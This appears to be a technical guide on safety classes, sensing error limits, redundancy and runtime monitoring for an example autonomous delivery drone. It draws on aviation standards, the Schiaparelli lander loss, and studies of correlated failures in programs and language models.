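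The advantage is that the car can keep working in a limited way instead of shutting down whenever conditions get worse. But Khastgir and colleagues note that the system that detects the hazard must itself meet ASIL D. The strictest work therefore moves to the detector. A class also determines what evidence the developer must gather before the machine enters service, and a car can't produce that evidence, such as an analysis of its code, while driving through worsening spray.

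It is better to fix the class in advance for each set of conditions and let the machine choose the safer conditions. Stopping a drone's motors could be in the lowest class on the ground and the highest in the air. The drone could also stay high for longer while it looks for a landing place, which would give the monitor more time. If the drone can't tell which conditions it is in, the strictest class should apply. Otherwise a wrong altitude reading could both trigger a motor shutdown and put it in the lowest class.

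### A four-class rule

The following illustrative rule keeps severity and recoverability separate and doesn't use scores.

| Class | Harm from a wrong decision | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight, or fully undoable | Little or nothing to prevent |
| 2 | Serious | Evidence shows that an independent means prevents the harm in time |
| 3 | Serious | Possible but uncertain |
| 4 | Serious | None once the system has taken the action |

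A consequence is slight if it rates as negligible on the military severity scale, and serious if it rates any worse. A financial loss that a refund covers in full counts as a harm that can be undone, but an injury never does. If the four kinds of failure (wrong, late, missing and uncalled for) lead to different classes, the decision gets the highest of them.

The boundary between classes 2 and 3 needs the most care, because moving a decision from class 3 to class 2 saves the developer work. Torres-Echeverria lists three conditions that process engineers apply to an independent layer of protection, which suit class 2 well. The layer must be effective in preventing the harm, independent of whatever started the problem and of the other layers, and open to audit. For an autonomous decision, the layer must also have time to spare in the worst credible conditions. If the developer can't show that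 it meets all four conditions, the decision stays in class 3. Someone outside the development team should check the claim.

The rule also has weaknesses. It groups a sprained wrist that causes a day off work with a mid-air collision, and a recovery that narrowly misses the class 2 standard with one that hardly ever works. A developer with many decisions may want more classes, but for the example drone, four are enough to separate decisions that the military matrix treats alike.

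### The drone's classes

| Decision | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D1 Reroute round bad weather | 1 | The worst harm is a delay, and the drone has minutes to correct the route |
| D3 Choose an emergency landing place | 2 | The monitor can divert the drone with 4.5 seconds to spare |
| D2 Turn away from another aircraft | 3 | A typical pilot has 6 seconds to spare, but a slow one is 2 seconds too late |
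| D4 Stop the motors and open the parachute | 4 | The drone can't restart its motors in the air |

D1 stays in class 1 only while the operator keeps to the weather limits and charge reserve behind its severity rating.

D3's class assumes that tests have confirmed the monitor's times in bad conditions, that the monitor doesn't depend on the same evidence as the original choice, and that the drone chooses its landing place at least 10 seconds before landing. In the last 5.5 seconds the monitor can't divert the drone in time, so the decision to continue the descent needs its own entry in class 4. The monitor must meet the requirements that would apply to D3 without it, since people on the ground now depend on it.

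D2 could move to class 2 if the drone detected other aircraft early enough for even a slow pilot to respond. The developer would still need tests with real pilots, and a separate source of warnings for aircraft the drone misses.

The class reflects how much depends on getting the decision right the first time. D2 is in a lower class than D4, even though a collision with an airliner could kill far more people than a falling drone, because a pilot can sometimes recover from a bad D2 decision but never from a bad D4 decision. The number of possible deaths still matters for the error limits, and D2 may well need stricter limits than another class 3 decision that could injure only one person.

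Requiring confirmation from a second sensor before stopping the motors would make a needless shutdown less likely, but D4 would stay in class 4 because the sensor can't help once the motors have stopped.

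## Turn the class into error limits for sensing

Once D3 is in class 2, the camera supplier still needs numbers to design to, such as how often the camera may miss a person and how soon it must report a fault. Aviation already sets numbers like these for satellite navigation, and the same measures work for other sensors.

### How to measure a sensing function

The engineer first chooses an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe for the operation. Five other measures describe how well the function performs.

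| Measure | Meaning | How the drone's height sensor could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How large the error normally is, usually the size it stays within 95% of the time | Readings are often several metres out |
| Integrity | How rarely the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning | It reads zero at 60 metres and gives no warning |
| Time to alert | The longest acceptable delay before the warning | The warning comes after the motors have stopped |
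| Continuity | How rarely the function drops out once the operation has begun | The reading disappears halfway through a landing |
| Availability | The share of the time that the function is usable | The sensor is out of order before take-off |

Good accuracy does not guarantee good integrity. A height sensor that is accurate to within a metre 95% of the time could be wrong by any amount the other 5%. The Amazon drones in Oregon cut their motors because their readings were badly wrong, not slightly imprecise.

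Integrity also trades off against continuity. A monitor that raises the alarm at the slightest sign of error lets few bad readings through, but it interrupts many landings that would have gone well.

### Satellite navigation for landing aircraft

*Annex 10 — Aeronautical Communications* (2018), a standard from the UN's aviation agency ICAO, sets limits for the satellite signals that guide aircraft. A non-precision approach uses the signals only for horizontal guidance. APV-I and APV-II are two grades of approach that add vertical guidance, and Category I is a precision approach.

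| | Non-precision | APV-I | APV-II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 220 m | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | No limit | 20 m | 8 m | 4 to 6 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 556 m | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | No limit | 50 m | 20 m | 10 to 35 m |
| Time to alert | 10 s | 10 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Highest integrity risk | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in 5 million per approach | Same as APV-I | Same as APV-I |
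| Highest continuity risk | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in 125,000 per 15 s | Same as APV-I | Same as APV-I |
| Availability | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% |

(ICAO has amended the annex since then. CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026), a summary from Fiji's aviation authority, still lists accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability as measures of navigation performance.)

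Only the vertical limits and the time to alert get stricter between APV-I and APV-II, so a more demanding operation doesn't need a better sensor in every respect. Basic GPS is not accurate enough for either approach, because the annex conservatively puts its vertical error at up to 73 metres 95% of the time. Aircraft also use corrections and warnings from networks that monitor the satellites.

A receiver can't measure its own error, because it would have to know its true position. It calculates a protection level instead, which is a bound that the error should almost never exceed. The monitoring network broadcasts how uncertain its corrections are for each satellite's clock and orbit, and for the delay in the upper atmosphere. The receiver adds the uncertainty from the lower atmosphere, its own noise and reflections off the aircraft. It then works out what all this means for the position,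 given where the satellites are in the sky. In simplified form:

protection level = *k* × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the position error, and *k* depends on the integrity requirement. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 10 million exceeds 5.33 standard deviations.

If σ is 3 metres vertically, the protection level is 16 metres, which is below the 20-metre alert limit for APV-II, so the aircraft may fly that approach. If the receiver loses a satellite and σ rises to 5 metres, the protection level rises to about 27 metres. The aircraft may no longer fly APV-II, even if its actual error is tiny, but it may still fly APV-I. The dangerous case is when the actual error exceeds the alert limit but the protection level does not, because the pilot then gets no warning.

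The integrity limit for an approach applies to each landing, not to the average of many. If the crew or operator knows the risk on one approach is too high, the aircraft should not fly it, however good the record so far. ICAO also sets a stricter limit for the satellite signal than for one aircraft's navigation, because a bad signal can mislead many aircraft at once. For cruising flight, it assumes an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour for a single aircraft but allows only 1 in 10 million per hour for the signal.

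### What each class tightens

ICAO sets its limits by type of operation. For an autonomous machine, the developer can set them by class, for example as follows.

| Class | Limits to tighten |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy and availability, as far as good service requires |
| 2 | Integrity, with credit for the recovery, and a time to alert that lets the recovery finish |
| 3 | Integrity, with no credit for the uncertain recovery, and a time to alert that gives it the best chance |
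| 4 | Integrity at the moment of action, with no credit, and a check that finishes before the system acts |

Time to alert counts towards the detection time in the time budget. ICAO allows 6 seconds for a Category I approach, which would be too long for D3. Adding 0.5 seconds to switch control and 4 seconds to divert would bring the recovery to 10.5 seconds, and the drone has only 10.

The continuity limit depends less on the class than on what the machine can do without the sensor. A pilot who loses guidance during an approach can usually climb away and try again, but a drone coming down with a failing battery can't. D3 and D4 therefore need good continuity, while D1 can wait for the next forecast. Poor availability before take-off only delays the parcel, provided the drone stays on the ground.

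### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander after the software released the parachute several kilometres above Mars. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a shortened version of the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to a wrong estimate of which way up the lander was.

The parachute opened as planned, but the lander then swung harder than its designers had predicted. For a moment, it turned faster than its motion sensor could measure, and the sensor set a "saturation" flag. While the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

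The radar altimeter then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. No check rejected a negative altitude.

Another check found that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After more than 5 seconds, the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it, and did so without checking the orientation estimate. About three seconds later, it released the parachute because the calculated altitude was below the limit for release. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

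The board found no sign that the motion sensor had malfunctioned. The designers believed the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured its duration when accepting the sensor. If the flag had lasted only that long, the landing would probably have succeeded.

Releasing the parachute was irreversible, so it belongs in class 4. The software should have required a plausible altitude before acting. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks that altitude is never negative and never drops from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. The radar echoes were also a clue that the lander was not upside down, since the radar could not have received them from the ground in that position.

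But after rejecting the bad altitude, the lander would still have needed another estimate to determine when to fire its thrusters. The board believed that the radar could have helped work out the true orientation, and that a soft landing might still have been possible.

The example drone needs similar checks for D4. If its height reading falls from 60 metres to zero within a second, the reading must be wrong, because even a free fall from there takes about 3.5 seconds. The developer also has to decide what the drone does after it rejects a reading, because a drone that ignores every strange reading could fail to deploy its parachute when it needs to.

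### How often the D3 camera may miss someone

Plausibility checks catch absurd readings, but an image of an empty field looks plausible even when someone is lying hidden in the long grass. For D3, the developer needs a limit on how often the camera misses people, which should be derived from how much harm is acceptable.

The carmakers' standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise without any malfunction, takes this approach. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, which may brake needlessly. The example allows needless braking no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions to get the average distance between them, and can then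 add a safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues call the benchmark conservative because not every needless stop leads to a crash.

For D3, the developer can estimate the steps between the error and the harm. The figures below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Allowed rate of harm | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Emergency landings | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Chosen spots that are occupied | 1 in 10 |
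| Recoveries that fail | 1 in 10 |

The allowed rate is the civil limit for a hazardous failure, which is D3's rating on that scale. Harm occurs only if the drone needs to land, the spot is occupied, the camera misses this, and the recovery fails:

rate of harm = landings per hour × share occupied × miss rate × share of recoveries that fail

10⁻⁷ = 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × miss rate × 10⁻¹

miss rate = 10⁻²

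The camera may therefore miss up to 1 in 100 occupied spots. Without the recovery, the last factor disappears and the limit is 1 in 1,000, a tenfold difference called the recovery credit.

Calculating the error limit from the decision makes it much easier to meet. Lohn calculates that if every wrong answer counted as a failure, an image classifier processing ten pictures a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to meet even the lowest aviation level, one failure in 1,000 hours. In 2020, even the best classifiers on a leading benchmark were wrong more than 1% of the time. D3's camera can have a far looser limit because its output matters only in rare emergencies and the monitor corrects most of its mistakes.

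The multiplication assumes that the camera's misses don't make a failed recovery more likely, but fog could hide people from both the camera and the monitor. If half of the recoveries failed when the camera missed someone, the limit would tighten to 1 in 500. The share of occupied spots also varies. It might be half over a busy market, which again gives 1 in 500. For the limit to hold for every landing, as ICAO requires for approaches, the developer has to use the market figure or keep the drone away from markets.

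The calculation also assigns the entire allowance to camera errors. But a drone may detect people and still land on them because of a software error, or a gust may carry it from an empty spot to an occupied one. If the developer reserves half the allowance for such cases, the camera must miss no more than 1 occupied spot in 200.

Perception failures may not be the largest source of risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a driverless car that meets hazards at junctions. The risk depended mainly on how often the driving software failed when perception was correct, because perception failures were rare. In one experiment, the failure rate was 0.001 after a perception failure and 0.000001 otherwise. At those rates, perception failures account for most of the risk only if they occur more than about once in 1,000 times. The rates are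 assumed, but a developer can repeat the calculation with measured ones before paying for a better camera.

Sensing also needs a limit on false alarms, because a camera that reports people everywhere never misses anyone but leaves the drone with nowhere to land. If the camera wrongly rejects 1 clear spot in 10, it rejects about 19% of all the spots it checks, including the occupied ones. If the drone has time to check three spots, it will reject all of them in about 1 emergency in 150, assuming independent errors. The developer has to weigh this against the harm that follows when the drone runs out of power.

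### Errors that last from frame to frame

D3's limit of 1 in 100 applies to a whole landing, but a camera takes many pictures on the way down. A requirement for a single picture would be convenient, because suppliers usually measure performance per picture.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives error limits for an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. A neural network checks each camera picture for the sign. The aircraft's safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

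The time available for detection determines how many pictures the network can process. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. In that time, the network processes 12 pictures.

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 pictures, so 7 misses are enough to lose it. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one picture. If the misses are independent, then

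P(sign missed) = sum over *k* = 7 to 12 of C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of 12. The result reaches the allowed limit when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, for which the formula gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000.

A network that misses the sign in one picture out of ten is good enough only if the misses are independent. Consecutive pictures show almost the same scene, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network misses the sign in all 12 pictures or in none, and the system misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit.

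Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent, and assumes independence only to set requirements, not to show that the system meets them. The developer still has to test the finished system on realistic sequences of pictures, against both the limit for whole signs and the limit for single pictures, so a supplier's figure for single pictures is weak evidence by itself. Pai also leaves false alarms to future work and says that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

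Even short gaps in detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway driving in which the car's perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. The car crashed in 27.3% of the runs. The vehicle had reappeared before the crash, but the control software treated it as a new object and started to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. A requirement should therefore limit how long a miss may last as well as how often misses occur.

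### Averages, unfamiliar scenes and confidence scores

Most detector errors do no harm, so comparing detectors by their average score on a benchmark (a shared set of test data), as developers often do, can be misleading. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rate each error by its effect on the car. They measure how much speed the car loses when the detector reports an object that isn't there, and how hard the car would have to brake or swerve when the detector misses one. On two public sets of driving data, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. They recommend using the ratings to find the errors worth studying, not to replace tests of the complete car.

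A camera can also meet its limit on average while missing some groups of people far too often. Suppose 90% of the people under the drone are standing adults, whom the camera misses 0.1% of the time, and 10% are children lying on the grass, whom it misses 9% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.99%, just within D3's limit, but the rate for the children is nine times the limit. *CODEI* (2025), a method for designing mobile robots, avoids this by stating the rates of missed and false detections separately for each kind of object and set of conditions. The D3 camera should likewise have to meet its limit for each group of people and each kind of light, not only overall.

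No test set covers everything, and EASA lists complete and representative data among the main challenges for machine learning in aviation. Lohn's experiments suggest that performance falls gradually as pictures become less like the training data. This is better than a sudden collapse, but it leaves no obvious point at which the drone should stop relying on its camera. A separate function can try to detect unfamiliar pictures. Lohn points out that this helps most when the system can switch to a safe mode or hand over to a human. Neither is available in D3, because an emergency landing is already the fallback and the pilot is too slow. The drone could still use the warning to choose a more familiar-looking spot, if it has time.

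Neural networks usually attach a confidence score to each answer, but this score is less trustworthy than a protection level. If the scores were reliable, about 1 in 100 of the spots that the network rated as 99% certain to be clear would be occupied. Nothing guarantees this, and the score may stay high for a scene unlike anything in the training data. A protection level is based on known sources of error and on data from ground stations that monitor the satellites. No ground station monitors the errors of the drone's camera. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in neural networks.

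*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which come closer to a protection level. For each true state of the machine, a contract lists the outputs that the machine's perception might give, such as any height within 2 metres of the true one. The contract must include every real output, at least in a stated range of surroundings, and the machine must stay safe whichever listed output it gets. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

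The proof depends on whether the data covered those surroundings. Contracts also work better for measuring things such as height than for detecting people. If the camera can miss someone, the list of possible outputs for an occupied spot has to include "nobody there", and no landing rule could be safe for every output on it. For D3, the developer has to work with miss rates instead.

### Risk ratios for avoiding other aircraft

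Regulators already have a measure for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, as the drone must do for D2:

risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system ÷ near mid-air collisions without it

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine out of ten. SORA sets targets by air risk class. Fukushima Robot Test Field's *無人航空機の運航リスク評価ガイドライン 付録５ 「戦術的対策」の性能要求とロバスト性* (2022), a Japanese guideline based on SORA, gives the following values and describes them as indicative.

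| Air risk class | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|
| a | No target |
| b | 0.66 |
| c | 0.33 |
| d | 0.1 |

At a ratio of 0.66, two-thirds of the near collisions still happen, which is tolerable only where other aircraft are rare. To turn the ratio into a rate of harm, the developer has to multiply it by the rate of near collisions without the system, and then by the share of near collisions that end in a collision.

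The ratio also depends on whether the drone turns in time after detecting the other aircraft. If it detects a share *d* of the aircraft on a collision course and a share *t* of its turns succeed, the ratio is 1 − *d* × *t*, leaving aside any new conflicts that the turns cause. If nine turns in ten succeed, the drone must detect about 74% of these aircraft in time for a ratio of 0.33, and all of them for a ratio of 0.1. A developer who wants to fly in class d therefore has to improve the turns as well as the sensor.

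Nobody can stage enough real near collisions to measure the ratio directly. A guide from ASTM International (2026) describes how to calculate it from simulated encounters, using models checked against flight tests. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024), which reports on flights with three sensors, concludes that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment. A good ratio quoted by a supplier may therefore not apply to a different drone or airspace.

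*Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* points out that Canada's guidance doesn't define the volume of air that the system must protect, so two developers could mean different things by a near collision. A developer who chose a smaller volume would have fewer near collisions to prevent, and might get a different risk ratio for the same equipment. The paper also finds that a sensor with more range than necessary is more likely to detect aircraft in time, but its analysis leaves out false alarms, which may increase as the sensor becomes more sensitive.

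Because D2 is in class 3, the developer should calculate its risk ratio assuming no help from the remote pilot. The drone then has to meet the target by itself, and a quick pilot makes it safer still.

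## Choose the redundancy and monitoring

A single sensor often fails to meet the limits for a class 3 or class 4 decision. The developer can buy a better sensor, add more channels, or put a monitor over the existing channel. A channel is a complete path from a measurement to a verdict, such as a gyroscope plus the software that uses its readings to determine whether the drone is out of control. Extra channels help only to the extent that they fail at different times, which is hard to arrange.

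### Duplicated channels and voting

A system with two copies of a channel can tell that something is wrong when their answers differ, but not which answer is right. This is enough if there is something safe to do when they disagree. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give the Airbus A310 as an example. Two programs on separate microprocessors control its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and the crew lands using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system built the same way turns the signals red when its programs disagree.

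In D4, a drone in the air has no safe default, because stopping the motors and keeping them running can both kill someone. It therefore needs a rule that gives an answer even when its channels disagree. Under one-of-two voting, the drone opens the parachute if either channel reports a loss of control. Two-of-two voting requires both channels to report it, and two-of-three voting requires at least two of the three.

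Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering needlessly during a flight and a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real loss of control. If *p* is that chance and the channels fail independently, then

both of two channels fail: *p*²

at least one of two fails: 2*p* − *p*²

at least two of three fail: 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Under one-of-two voting, one faulty channel can cause a needless deployment, but both must fail for the drone to miss a necessary one; two-of-two voting reverses this.

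| Voting rule | Needless deployment | Missed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One-of-two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two-of-two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Two-of-three | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

Adding a second channel therefore makes one kind of error much rarer and the other twice as likely. The choice between the voting rules depends on how often the drone loses control, because the system can miss a needed deployment only when that happens. If the drone loses control once in 10,000 flights, one-of-two voting would bring down about 20 healthy drones for every one that needed its parachute.

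On the same assumption, two-of-two voting would cause about 1.2 errors of either kind per million flights, compared with 3 for two-of-three. The case for a third channel is that a missed deployment is the worse error, because the drone falls at full speed. A third channel also helps when one channel goes dead, because the remaining two can still agree to open the parachute, whereas a two-of-two system can no longer open it.

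D2 needs a different rule because missing an aircraft is much worse than a needless turn. The drone should probably turn if either of two sensors detects an aircraft. Boeing's revised MCAS works more like two-of-two voting, since it activates only if two sensors agree. This makes sense because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

### One cause, several failures

The table assumes no common-cause failures, in which one event makes two or more channels fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. On the drone, a hard jolt, a voltage drop or a bad software update could do the same.

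Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats all three channels at once, and that the other 95% are independent. For two-of-three voting, leaving out a negligible term,

P(failure) = 0.05*p* + 3 × (0.95*p*)²

= 0.00005 + 0.0000027

= about 0.000053

The system's chance of failure is 1 in 19,000 instead of 1 in 333,000, for both needless and missed deployments. Shared failures make up only 5% of each channel's failures but 95% of the whole system's.

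Adding channels beyond three hardly reduces the chance of failure. With five channels and a majority of three, it is still about 1 in 20,000, because the shared causes make all five fail together. Halving the shared part to 2.5% would reduce the three-channel system's chance of failure to about 1 in 36,000. The developer should therefore spend money on making the channels different before buying more of them.

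The usual way to do this is to use different kinds of sensor. For D4, one channel could measure the drone's tumbling with a gyroscope, another its rate of fall from air pressure, and the third could compare each motor's speed with the speed the software commanded. Rain or a blocked pressure port would then be unlikely to corrupt all three measurements. But the channels may still share a battery, a clock or a piece of code, and they always share the component that counts their votes. If that component fails once in 10,000 times, the system will fail at least that often, however good the channels are.

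### Programs and models that fail together

The 5% is an assumption, and research on software suggests it may be optimistic. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

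The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson describe did not come from the specification. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not apply to other software. Knight and Leveson conclude that voting may achieve less than theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

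AI-written code has a similar weakness. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among three programs raised reliability from 88% to 90%, which was 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all three programs, voting achieved only 27% of that gain. Using five programs was barely better than using three, and varying the instructions to the model made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and a backup matters most in unusual conditions like these.

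For two channels with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, independent errors mean that both are wrong at once 0.5% of the time. This rises to at most 5%, when the first model is wrong every time the second is.

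In D4, a 5% shared part corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Gorbett and colleagues studied language models that judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal states, they measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At a correlation of 0.26, two D4 channels would both miss a loss of control about 1 time in 3,800 instead of 1 in a million. This is only an illustration, because the language models were wrong far more often than a D4 channel and were judging very different things.

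A model from another family is not necessarily a good backup, and each model's accuracy often matters more than its family. Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of false statements that two models both accepted. Mixing families lowered that share from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

It is also unclear whether better models share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The first study measured how often models gave the same wrong answer, and the second measured how often they failed the same tests, so they may both be right. A developer has to measure the errors of the channels that the drone will use.

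For a system with three channels, the developer should count the tests in which all three fail, because testing the channels in pairs isn't enough. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and finds that on open-ended mathematics and code, correlations between pairs understate how often all the models fail together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

### When another channel makes matters worse

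Even if channels fail independently, voting helps only if each one is right more than half the time. If three channels are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

Voting can also be less accurate than the best single channel, even when most of the channels are good. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right.

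*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested combinations of cameras and detection networks on a simulated car, which is closer to the drone's situation. With one central camera, one network scored 0.522 on a standard accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect. Adding four cameras, mounted 30 or 60 centimetres to either side, and taking a majority vote reduced the score to 0.374. The test counted only objects visible to the central camera, and the side cameras had a poorer view of these, so they often outvoted it.

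Giving the central camera's picture to different networks worked better. The majority vote's score rose to 0.609 with four networks, then fell to 0.559 when Nagao and Machida added a fifth, the weakest. However, the best network scored 0.588 alone, so the other three added only 0.021. Before adopting a vote, the developer should compare it with the best single channel, not the average one.

### Splitting an assurance level between parts

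Published standards give some credit for independence. ISO 26262 lets carmakers divide a safety requirement between independent parts, which can have lower ASILs than the whole. If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and ordinary quality management as 0, the parts' numbers must add up to the number for the whole. A developer can therefore meet ASIL D with two parts at ASIL B, with one at C and one at A, or with one at D and one with no ASIL.

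The developer must show that no single cause can make both parts fail, and still put them together and test them to the original level. Splitting also doesn't relax the numerical targets for random hardware failures.

ARP4754, SAE's guide to developing civil aircraft systems, has a similar rule. If a catastrophic failure can occur only when two independent functions both go wrong, the developer may assign level A to one and a level as low as C to the other, or level B to both. A function that could cause the failure alone would need level A.

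Both rules assume that separate teams seldom make matching mistakes, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested. But the standards are fairly cautious, because reducing two functions from level A to level B is a much smaller concession than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Regulators have been stricter about machine learning. The 2024 edition of EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* does not allow a reduced assurance level for any item inside a machine-learning component. EASA also said it would not initially accept machine-learning components containing items at level A or B. Its reason is that few systems have flown under the guidance, and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives. EASA plans to reconsider once it has more experience.

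The studies of shared errors give another reason for caution, because two teams that train networks on the same public pictures may create the same blind spot even if they share no code. If one network isn't good enough, a developer should not be able to meet the requirement just by training it a second time and using both versions.

### A simple monitor over a complex function

A second channel can do an easier job rather than repeat the first channel's. Control engineers proposed this "Simplex" architecture in the 1990s, and the computer scientist Lui Sha later described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". For example, the software that plans a drone's route may have to account for weather, battery charge, noise and delivery times, but a monitor only needs to check that the drone is still inside its permitted area.

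The drone standard ASTM F3269 applies the idea to functions that a developer can't certify in the usual way, such as neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's second edition, explain the design in their paper *ASTM F3269*. In the 2021 version, the monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If either looks unsafe, the monitor disconnects the function and starts a recovery function, such as climbing away or landing.

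The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work, so it must trigger some distance before the real limit. It also needs a rule for giving control back. Without one, a drone near the boundary could switch rapidly between the two functions.

The complex function can then be less trustworthy, but the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them. This is still worthwhile if they are much simpler. It also lets the developer improve the complex function later without repeating most of the certification work.

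Nagarajan and colleagues require both a working monitor and a working recovery for every condition in which the complex function may operate. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation in that condition. The last 5.5 seconds of D3's descent, which are in class 4, lack this coverage, but the drone can't avoid them because it has to land.

A monitor is simple only when the limit it enforces is simple. An experimental cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center has a monitor that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, and this monitor needs only the drone's position. A monitor for D3 would have to detect whether anyone is on the ground below, which is nearly as hard as choosing the landing place.

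EASA gives such monitors a smaller role. It accepts monitoring with a conventional backup to cover gaps in the evidence about how a network was trained or why it gives its answers. The monitor may need to be independent of the network, and it can't make up for an incomplete safety assessment. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report, also examines run-time monitoring but recommends new standards specific to AI.

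### If D3's monitor uses the same camera

The cheapest way to build D3's monitor is to connect it to the camera the drone already has. The monitor might run different software, but dirt on the lens, glare or long grass would hide a person from both the monitor and the system it checks. Nagarajan and colleagues warn against this kind of dependence. Data from an unassured source must pass checks before a monitor uses it, but a consistency check is unlikely to reveal a person who doesn't appear in the image.

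Suppose that sharing a camera makes the recovery fail 1 time in 2 instead of 1 in 10. The camera may then miss at most 1 occupied spot in 500 instead of 1 in 100, the same limit as when fog affects both the camera and the recovery. If the developer has already bought a camera that just meets the 1-in-100 limit, the drone will cause harm at five times the allowed rate.

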